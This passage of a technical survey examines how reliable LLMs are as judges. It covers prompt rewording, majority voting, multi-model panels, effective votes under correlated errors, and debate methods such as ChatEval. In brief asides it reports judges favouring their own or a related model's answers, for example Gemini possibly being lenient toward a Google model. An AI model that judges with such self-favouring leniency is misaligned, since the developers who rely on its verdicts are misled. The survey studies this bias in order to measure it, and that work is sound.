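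Five runs of the same model with a fixed prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters) of 0.89. Subasic and colleagues report that agreement fell to 0.24 across different wordings of the prompt, although the averages in their breakdown by task and model come to 0.40. People given the same reworded instructions agreed at 0.80. The judges were more stable when the question had a concrete standard. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on whether the evidence supported an answer, but only 0.26 on the overall quality of a reply in a conversation.

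The wording could also change which model ranked first. On a test of factual question answering, a new wording changed the rank positions of the four models in 43.3% of cases, but on a test of conversations the ranking never changed. Each ranking was based on only 100 examples, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

Rewording looks unusually harmful compared with a fixed prompt because the temperature was so low. At temperature 0.7, agreement between five runs of the same prompt was only 0.39, so rewording changed verdicts about as much as ordinary sampling does. More samples can average out the random variation between runs, but not the effect of the wording.

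To see why, suppose a judge's score for a text has three parts: its average score over all reasonable wordings, a shift caused by the wording at hand, and random variation in the run. If the shift has variance σ_w² and the random part has variance σ_r², the variance of a mean of n scores is

σ_w² + σ_r²/n for n runs of one prompt

(σ_w² + σ_r²)/n for one run of each of n prompts

if the shifts are independent. With both variances at 0.25, a single score has a variance of 0.50. Five runs of one prompt reduce it to 0.30, and no number of further runs will bring it below 0.25. Five different wordings reduce it to 0.10 for the same number of calls. An error that the judge makes under every wording remains in both cases.

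Subasic and colleagues compared several rules for combining the scores from five wordings. They measured each rule's Pearson correlation with human scores, which is like Spearman's but uses the scores instead of their ranks. The datasets were UPHELD (which tests whether two texts match in meaning and style), Topical-Chat, and LLM-Arena (which has open-ended questions).

| Rule | UPHELD | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
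|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score with over half the votes, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Score with over half the votes, mean for other items | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend accepting a score only if it gets more than half the votes. This rule has an unfair advantage in comparisons because it drops the items on which the prompt wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest. On questions with more than two possible scores, only 59% of items had a majority score. When the remaining items are given the mean score, the rule beats a plain mean on only one of the three datasets. The mean is therefore safer for a developer who needs a score for every text. Taking the most common score did worse than the original prompt alone on two datasets.

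Some of the mean's advantage may come from repeating the judgment rather than from varying the wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the mean with five samples from a single prompt.

### Judges that reason at length

Extra samples still help some reasoning models used as judges. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.6 on ranking several answers by how well they followed a user's instructions. The judge either gave a separate yes/no verdict on each requirement or compared the answers in pairs. The figures below are Kendall correlations with the human ranking.

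| Judge and task | One vote | Three | Five | Nine | One vote, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, requirements | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.484 | 0.480 | 0.284 |
| GLM-4.6, pairs | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.302 | 0.293 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-32B, requirements | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-32B, pairs | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.106 |

Gains levelled off after about five votes. For GLM-4.6 on separate requirements, five votes added 0.062, less than half of the 0.138 that reasoning added. A better model helped more than either voting or reasoning. On the same task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 without voting, and people scored 0.755.

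Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a similar limit with six reasoning judges. Each judge decided whether a long research report or a coding agent's log met one stated requirement. Voting helped more on the coding logs than on the reports, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

The exact instructions affected scores much more than rerunning the same prompt did. On the coding logs, the standard deviation of a judge's overall score between runs was 0.25 to 1.08 points. Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. This instruction changes the standard as well as the wording, but a developer who only repeated the original prompt would not see its effect.

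Majority voting has another weakness when a judge can declare a tie. If five of nine runs prefer answer A, the vote returns A whether the other four declare a tie or prefer B, although the result with ties is much stronger evidence that A is at least as good as B. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that single verdicts from reasoning judges are still noisy, and proposed a method that models all three outcomes instead of only picking the one with the most votes.

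Repeated runs can also show which verdicts are uncertain, but another method may do this with less compute. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates a reasoning judge's confidence from its internal activations. The probe's estimates matched the judge's actual accuracy better than estimates from repeated sampling did, and needed about a tenth of the compute. The probe only works if the developer can access those activations, which commercial providers generally do not expose.

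Voting becomes expensive when the judge's input is long. The coding logs that Peng and colleagues used averaged 49,400 tokens. GPT-5.4's list price in March 2026 was $2.50 per million input tokens, so checking one requirement with five separate calls would cost about 62 cents, plus any charge for reasoning. The cost would be lower if the provider charged for the prompt only once or reused a stored copy of it.

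On shorter texts, paying for some reasoning can be better value than paying for more votes. In Frohn's test, 1,000 calls to GPT-5.4 without reasoning cost $3.22, so seven separate votes on each of 1,000 items would cost about $22.50. Seven votes gave a kappa of 0.714, while a single call at low reasoning effort reached 0.760 and cost $3.95 per 1,000 items. But low reasoning effort reduced kappa by about 0.05 for the Mini and Nano versions, so a developer would need to test each model before choosing.

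## Panels of different models that vote independently

Asking one judge repeatedly, or rewording its prompt, does not remove the errors it makes every time, but another model may not share them. In a panel, several models each give a verdict without seeing the others', and a program combines the results. The other members can outvote a single model that misses an error in a response, but not a majority that misses it, so the value of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong about the same items.

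### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for panels. At the time, developers mostly used GPT-4 as the judge, which was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. The researchers, at Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different families (related models built by one company): Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged every text independently. For verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", the majority decided. For scores from 1 to 5, the researchers took the mean, because three judges often fail to produce a majority.

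In the main test, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Human annotators made the same decision. The judges' kappa with the annotators on three sets of questions was:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
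| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did Haiku alone. The panel's kappa was 0.014 higher than its best member's on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. Most of its lead over GPT-4 therefore came from GPT-4 doing badly. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was relying on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed 72% of the gap to the panel.

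Voting helped more in ranking nine models. The researchers compared each judge's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The panel's Kendall correlation was 0.778, against 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the panel put four in the wrong order and GPT-4 six. The panel was also more even-handed. The researchers measured how far each judge's estimate of a model's accuracy was from the human estimate on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, two sets of questions that take several searches to answer. Overall, the standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

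At 2024 prices, the three small models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, or seven to eight times as much. The panel was cheaper because its models were small, and a single small model would have been cheaper still. A panel of three equally expensive models costs three times as much as one of them.

The question-answering test was also much easier than error detection, because every judge was given the right answer and only had to check whether another answer matched it. Verga and colleagues left mathematics and reasoning, where judges struggle most, to later work.

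### Weighting each vote by the model's own standing

A simple majority gives a weak judge as much say as a strong one. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, proposed peer ranking, in which the models that wrote the answers also judge them, and models whose answers do well get more say. (They also had pairs of models discuss a comparison before deciding.)

Every model compares every pair of answers to each question, in both orders. For each reviewer r and contestant c, a program calculates the win rate W(r, c), the share of c's comparisons that it wins according to r, counting a tie as half a win. It then finds the weights step by step:

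1. Give all reviewers the same weight, adding up to 1.
2. Score each contestant with the weighted average of its win rates, score(c) = Σᵣ α(r) · W(r, c), where α(r) is the weight of reviewer r.
3. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then divide them by their sum.
4. Use the results as the reviewers' new weights and return to step 2, until the weights stop changing.

Suppose three models give each other these win rates:

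| Reviewer | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the scores are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.33. Rescaling turns them into weights of 0.53, 0.47 and 0. After a few more rounds the weights settle at 0.57, 0.43 and 0, so C's favorable judgments of its own answers no longer count, and the final scores are 0.71, 0.59 and 0.20.

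The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring model a weight of zero, however well it judges, so a panel of three becomes a panel of two. A and B still vote on their own answers. When Li, Patel and Du removed those votes, the results got worse. They also tested a version based on Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a verdict from a higher-weighted reviewer changes the ratings more.

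They report that peer ranking brought the models' ranking closer to the human one on 80 open-ended questions. The method assumes that a model that writes better answers is also a better judge. This is doubtful, since GPT-4, the most capable judge that Verga and colleagues tested, had the lowest kappa on Natural Questions. The weights also depend only on how the models rate each other's answers, so the calculation can't detect an error that the whole group shares. For example, if most of the models prefer long answers, those that write long answers will get the most weight.

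### How many independent votes a panel contains

The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The calculation is the same as for repeated samples from one model, with separate voters in place of the samples. If nine judges erred independently and each was right 67.5% of the time on a two-option question, their majority would be right 87% of the time.

LLM judges don't err independently. Let a judge's error on an item be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two judges' errors, written φ (phi), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. If the errors of n judges all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is

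(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ)

For independent judges φ is 0, which leaves σ² / n. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. On the first test set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise the number toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average.

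These judges were wrong on about 32% of items. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 11% of items. With an error correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on about 19%. When one judge is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is about 59%.

### Nine judges against the best of the nine

Kohli used three test sets from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each set, spread evenly across low, medium and high disagreement among the labellers, and treated the most common human label as correct. Kohli also used 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench as a fourth test set.

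The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They answered at temperature 0, with a single word on the ChaosNLI sets. To estimate what independent voting would achieve, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated each judge's votes independently with the same error rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
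|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On SNLI it was 6.5 points worse than its best member, because less accurate judges that made similar errors outvoted the best one. Removing a single judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases, including by 1.3 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was removed.

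Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy. On 51 items all nine judges were wrong, so no method of choosing among their verdicts could have found the right label.

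Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the overlap. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies (Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek). Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective votes to 1.93. Chain-of-thought prompting also made the errors more alike. It cut the effective votes on MNLI to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match.

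Some of the shared errors, but not most, probably come from items with no clear answer, where the judges may be agreeing on a defensible minority view. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

### Cleverer ways of counting the votes

To give better judges more influence, Kohli first weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on a separate part of the data. This added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets.

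The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates without needing correct labels. It estimates the labels from the votes, uses them to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. On AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent votes, the best result of any stable method. On MNLI it was 1.3 points worse than the majority vote. The method assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed, so judges that share an error look reliable because they agree with each other.

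A third method gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Even with newer models, a panel's majority vote can be only about as accurate as its best single judge. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people two versions of a chatbot answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. People answered six questions about each pair, such as which version they preferred overall. Eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to predict people's answers. When the advertisement had a "sponsored" label, the majority vote was right 47.9% of the time and the best single judge 48.1%. Without the label, the figures were 50.4% and 50.3%.

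The judges shared a preference that voting could not cancel. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges preferred it after the answer. Ai and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on people's choices, and it reached 50.5% when the advertisement was labeled and 55.8% when it was not. Those choices contained information that the eight much larger models together did not supply.

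### Why a panel can still be the better choice

Comparing a panel with its best member is partly unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which member is best without correct labels. The best judge also changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI with 84.2% but scored only 68.3% on MNLI. A developer who chose it for its SNLI result would have done 3.7 points worse on MNLI than with the panel. The panel's MNLI score was also 4.5 points above its members' average.

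A small set of labels may not be enough to identify the best single judge. With 100 labelled items, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of four points, so judges of similar quality are hard to tell apart. A panel offers some protection against picking a poor judge. A developer with several hundred labels for the actual task needs that protection much less.

In one large application, a panel did beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel at Amazon to check product data in four languages. Each of 12,726 items paired a product description with a claimed value, such as the colour silver. A model-based pipeline had already labelled each value as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the description. Seven models from different companies then judged every item with three different prompts, giving 21 judges. The judges' errors had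 an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)). Yet the majority matched the final labels on 95.0% of items, and no single judge did better.

However, the way the researchers produced the final labels favoured the panel. On 11,310 items the panel's majority agreed with the original label, and the researchers accepted that label without human review. A judge that disagreed with the majority on one of these items therefore counted as wrong, even if it was right. Experts decided only the remaining 1,416 items, and the panel was right on 786 of them, or 56%. In an audit of 400 accepted labels, an expert overturned 12. Allowing for such errors, the panel's accuracy was probably closer to 93% than 95%, and one of its members might have been just as accurate.

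The same counts can be used to measure how well the panel detected wrong labels, a task close to error detection. The panel disputed 1,416 labels, of which 946 were wrong, a precision of 67%. The audit suggests it accepted roughly 270 other wrong labels, which would make its recall about 78%. Scarinci and colleagues report a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 95.2%. Those figures don't follow from the counts, so they may be based on a different definition.

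Two other results are less affected by this problem. Three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%, so varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. The expert overturned none of the 100 audited labels on which all 21 judges had agreed. Unanimous labels were more reliable here than in Kohli's tests, perhaps because a product description often states the answer.

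The formula for effective votes describes how much the average of the judges' errors varies but leaves out how accurate each judge is, so it does not predict whether a panel will beat its best member. If the members are about equally good, a panel with only two or three effective votes can beat all of them. If one member is much better than the rest, as on SNLI, the others can make the vote less accurate.

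### Counting effective votes in other ways

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and used the same three ChaosNLI tasks. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges had about two effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had. But this measure treats all wrong answers the same. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, it counts the second and third labels as equally wrong, even though a judge that chooses the second is closer to human opinion.

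Li, Yu and Li therefore asked how many randomly chosen people would match the panel. One version of this comparison measures how close the votes come to the full human split. On the item with the 60/30/10 split, the votes of m random people have an expected squared error of 0.54 / m. If the panel's votes split 80/20/0, its squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.06, which is the expected error for nine people. Over all items, the panel did much worse than in this example.

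Another version ignores how large the judges' deviations from the human split are and measures only how varied they are. The three counts for the same 32 judges were:

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from shared errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| People who would come as close to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| People whose deviations would be as varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

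The same panel thus counts as 2 to 6.5 votes, depending on what the developer wants from it. A higher count does not mean better verdicts, because judges can disagree in many ways and all be far from the human answer. The count based on shared errors is the most relevant for error detection, where a response either contains an error or does not.

Li, Yu and Li also looked for better panels by testing every possible group of five and of seven judges from the 32, on the three tasks and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some groups were both more accurate and more varied than the group of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two members of that group was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the measure of variety by 25% to 56%. The removed judges had ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements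 between 15th and 32nd.

Weaker judges can improve a panel if their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time but make exactly the same errors, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. With one of these judges and two that are right only 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 82.6% of the time if all three err independently.

The measured gains are about one to eleven items in 1,000, much smaller than the increase in variety might suggest. The search also compared thousands of groups using the correct labels, so some of the gain may be luck that would not carry over to new items. Checking which judges make the same errors before paying for all of them is worthwhile, but this also takes labelled data.

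### Different weights for different items

A judge may be good at assessing translations and poor at assessing conversations, so a fixed weight can't suit every item. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that sets new weights for each item. Six small models each give a probability for every possible score. A small network, trained on human scores, uses these probabilities to set each judge's weight for that item. The method then combines the weighted probabilities and takes the expected score.

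It combines the judges' probabilities with a geometric mean, which favors scores the judges agree on. Suppose one judge gives a low score 90% probability and a high score 10%, and an equally weighted judge gives them 1% and 99%. An ordinary average gives the low score 45.5%, while a geometric mean, rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 100%, gives it 23%. In error detection, this could let a confident judge that has missed an error overrule another that has found it, unless the network has learned to give the confident judge little weight.

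On ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale, JudgeMoE's average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. The best single judge and fixed weights that allowed for overlapping errors both averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over either could have been chance. After adding six more combinations, Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant average gain of 0.039 over the best single judge, with improvements in 12 of the 16 cases. This was a demanding comparison because they picked the best single judge separately for each case, with hindsight. However, the method needs human scores for training, and the targets were ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, not yes/no labels for errors.

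### How many judges are enough

Small panels of recent models also seem to bring most of the benefit. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity using three prompts and four scales, and the researchers converted all scores to a 1-to-7 scale. They measured bias as the average difference between a judge's ratings and people's ratings over the whole set.

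Averaging three judges that used different models, and could also use different prompts and scales, reduced this bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When the prompt and scale stayed the same, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and going beyond three helped little.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Averaging reduced the mean bias from 0.07 to about 0.04 points for sentiment, and from 0.16 to about 0.10 for toxicity. Bias of this kind is also easier to cancel than errors on particular items. If one model generally rates too high and another too low, their average comes out about right, even if both fail to detect the same insult.

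Vaugrante and Hagendorff also gave the judges 600 difficult questions with reference answers and asked whether a model's answers were correct. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes. In 97% of its errors, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wrong answer, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another Google model had written the answers, so Gemini may have been lenient towards a related model. A developer who mainly wants to catch wrong answers has reason to prefer the stricter judge, or to flag an answer when any member of the panel rejects it.

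This test can't show how often the judges shared a mistake. The researchers treated an answer as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it, which settled 553 of the 600 items. If nearly all the judges agreed on a wrong answer, it was scored as correct.

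## Debate and discussion between judges

Judges in a debate, unlike those on a panel, receive each other's verdicts and reasons and can revise their own before the final decision. One judge's correct objection can alert the others to an error they missed, but their arguments can also lead that judge to withdraw the objection.

### Debate on reasoning problems

Like self-consistency, debate between models started as a way to answer questions. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same question to several copies of ChatGPT. Each copy answered separately, then read the others' solutions and answered again. One question asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed the number of rubies and got 225 gems, while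 another calculated it and got the correct total, 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

In the main tests, three agents debated for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, one agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote of three agents scored 69.0%, and debate scored 81.8%. On 100 problems from GSM8K, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, so debate beat the vote by four problems, about one standard error. Debate also raised accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from 63.9% to 71.1%. Du and colleagues did not compare this with a vote because they considered the agents' responses hard to compare, although a program could have counted the letters chosen.

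Some debates reached the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote cannot do. Others settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently confirmed. When all the copies of a model started with the same answer, getting any of them to change it was very hard. Debate between copies of one model is therefore unlikely to correct the errors the model makes every time.

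Debate also takes more model calls than a vote. With three agents, a vote takes three calls. A two-round debate takes six if the first round consists of the initial answers, as in Du and colleagues' illustrations. The standard debate in *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) has two rounds of revision after the initial answers, so it takes nine calls.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different method, also called debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who was a person in the original proposal.

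### How ChatEval works

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, used debate for judging. Every agent gets the same basic prompt, with the question, the two answers and a request to score each answer from 1 to 10, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The prompt also says that other referees have the same task, shows the discussion so far and gives the agent one of five roles:

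- General Public is interested in the story and wants news of the investigation.
- Critic checks for clear and fluent writing, questions the other referees' judgments and proposes an alternative when the answers seem equally good.
- News Author checks consistency with the original article.
- Psychologist studies human behavior.
- Scientist has a background in scientific method and critical thinking.

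The references to a story and an article suit news summaries, and earlier work on judging summaries inspired Chan and colleagues' choice of roles. But they also used the roles on open-ended questions, which have no article to check the answers against. None of the roles includes an instruction to look for false statements in these answers.

Chan and colleagues compared three ways of passing messages between agents. In the one-by-one strategy, the agents speak in a fixed order and each reads what the others have said before it. In simultaneous talk, all agents write at the same time and read each other's messages only after the turn ends, so the speaking order has no effect. The third strategy adds another model that summarizes each turn, and the agents read the summary instead of the messages.

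By default, two agents speak one after the other for two turns each at temperature 0, so each debate takes four calls. The agents do not have to agree at the end. The final judgment is the majority vote if they give preferences, or the average if they give scores. The main experiments also corrected for position bias. If each debate ran in both answer orders, this would take eight calls, compared with two for a single judge.

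Chan and colleagues reproduce a debate about two similar lists of ways to deal with stress. The first agent prefers the second list because it has more detail, the second agent points out that the first list is more concise, and the third considers them equally good. After another turn, the verdict is a tie, which matches the human label. In the printed exchange, the agents mostly weigh detail against brevity and never check whether the advice is correct.

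### How much the debate added

On the 80 questions of FairEval, debate improved both judges. The numbers of correct verdicts are in brackets:

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.8% (43) | 61.3% (49) |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 58.7% (47) | 62.5% (50) |
| ChatEval | 60.0% (48) | 63.8% (51) |

ChatEval got five more questions right than a single agent with ChatGPT, and two more with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues' method, which combines several separate runs in both answer orders without discussion, came within one question of ChatEval for both models. Individual human annotators matched the majority label 71.7% of the time on average.

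On Topical-Chat, Chan and colleagues compared ChatEval with G-Eval, which gives a single judge written evaluation steps. The Spearman correlations with human ratings for GPT-4 were:

| Method | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |
| Single agent | 0.532 | 0.591 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.658 |
| ChatEval | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.684 |

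ChatEval's average correlation was 0.096 higher than G-Eval's, but a single agent with ChatEval's prompt was already 0.070 higher, so debate added only 0.026. Debate also lowered the correlation for groundedness, which is how well a response uses the facts supplied to it. Of the four qualities, groundedness is the closest to factual accuracy. With ChatGPT as the judge, debate raised the average from 0.544 to 0.552, still below the 0.585 of G-Eval with GPT-3.5.

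Debate improved correlation with human judgments by about 4% over a single agent using the same prompt. A later survey, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), reports an improvement of about 10–16% "over single-agent prompting", but those percentages come from the comparison with G-Eval.

All the agents in a debate were copies of the same model and differed only in their roles and their place in the discussion. When Chan and colleagues gave both ChatGPT agents the same role, accuracy on FairEval fell to 53.8%, the same as for a single agent. Both formats in which the agents spoke simultaneously scored 55%, one more correct answer than a single agent. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

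Accuracy rose to 62.5% with three or four agents and fell with five. However, the comparison of message strategies also had three agents speak one by one for two turns, and their accuracy was 60%. Different roles may explain this gap of two questions, but it is as large as GPT-4's entire gain from debate.

### ChatEval's design in later tests

ChatEval did much worse on questions with objectively right answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested it on the 350 pairs of answers in their benchmark, *JudgeBench*. Two GPT-4o agents, General Public and Critic, took up to four turns in total and then scored both answers separately. ChatEval got 34.0% of the pairs right. A single GPT-4o judge that named the better answer without explaining its choice got 50.9%, and one that solved the problem itself before comparing the answers got 56.6%.

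The scoring explains part of this gap. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and a tie in both orders or two contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. Averages of two whole-number scores can easily tie, while the simpler GPT-4o judge had to choose an answer. But the better GPT-4o judge could also declare a tie, and it still led by 22.6 points.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used the General Public and Critic roles, with newer models. General Public judges first, Critic responds, and General Public has the last word. The instructions encourage Critic to give a different verdict. The researchers counted how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the answers, lengthened one of them, said in the prompt that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason about the task first.

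After one round of debate, verdicts were less stable for every pair of models and every change to the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3 judged MT-Bench answers alone, 82.1% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped. When it debated with a copy of itself, this fell to 71.5% after one round and was 71.7% after three.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't separate bias from randomness. A critic whose prompt encourages disagreement may just make the verdict less predictable. The critic's quality also matters. With a critic modified so that answer order could not affect it, GPT-4o-mini's stability when the answers were swapped rose from 79.3% without debate to 83.1% after three rounds.

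Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested a different form of debate on yes/no verdicts. Three small models of at most 14 billion parameters each decided whether an answer was correct, then criticized and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration. The judges were given the reference answer, and the best ones were right almost 90% of the time on their own, so they had little to learn from discussion.

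### Three other designs

Researchers have also tried other ways for judges to share information. *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) arranged reviewers in layers. Li, Patel and Du, who proposed peer ranking, also had pairs of models discuss their reviews. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) had one model question another about a factual claim.

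| Design | What the models exchange | Who decides | Calls per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEval | Comments and scores over two turns | Vote or average of the agents | 4 |
| Layered network | One set of written reviews | Vote or average of the reviewers | 9 with four reviewers |
| Peer discussion | Reviews, then up to four replies | The two reviewers, by agreement | Up to 6 |
| Cross-examination | Questions and answers | The examiner | About 10 or more |

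A separate model can also read the debate and decide, as in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026). On exam questions, this helped most when small models debated and a strong model judged them. The benefit shrank when stronger models debated, so some of it probably came from the judge's own knowledge.

### Reviewers in layers

In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a model first reads the question and both answers, then lists angles for comparing the answers, such as relevance or accuracy. In the first layer, a separate reviewer for each angle writes an assessment and scores both answers. In the second layer, each reviewer reads all of these reviews, including its own, and scores the answers again, considering every angle. The final verdict comes from a vote or an average. With four angles, this takes one model call for the list and eight for the reviews.

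All the reviewers in the main tests were copies of GPT-3.5. The researchers used FairEval, PandaLM (999 comparisons) and LLMEval², a collection of 2,553 comparisons that they assembled from 15 datasets:

| Votes counted | FairEval | PandaLM | LLMEval² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method, no discussion | 58.7% | 71.5% | 57.4% |
| First layer only | 61.3% | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Second layer only | 61.9% | 74.5% | 59.6% |
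| Both layers | 61.9% | 75.7% | 60.4% |

Using only the votes of the first-layer reviewers, who have not read each other's reviews, gives between half and four fifths of the total gain. Reading the other reviews changed accuracy by less than one point on each dataset and slightly lowered it on PandaLM. Counting both layers worked best, but this also doubles the number of votes.

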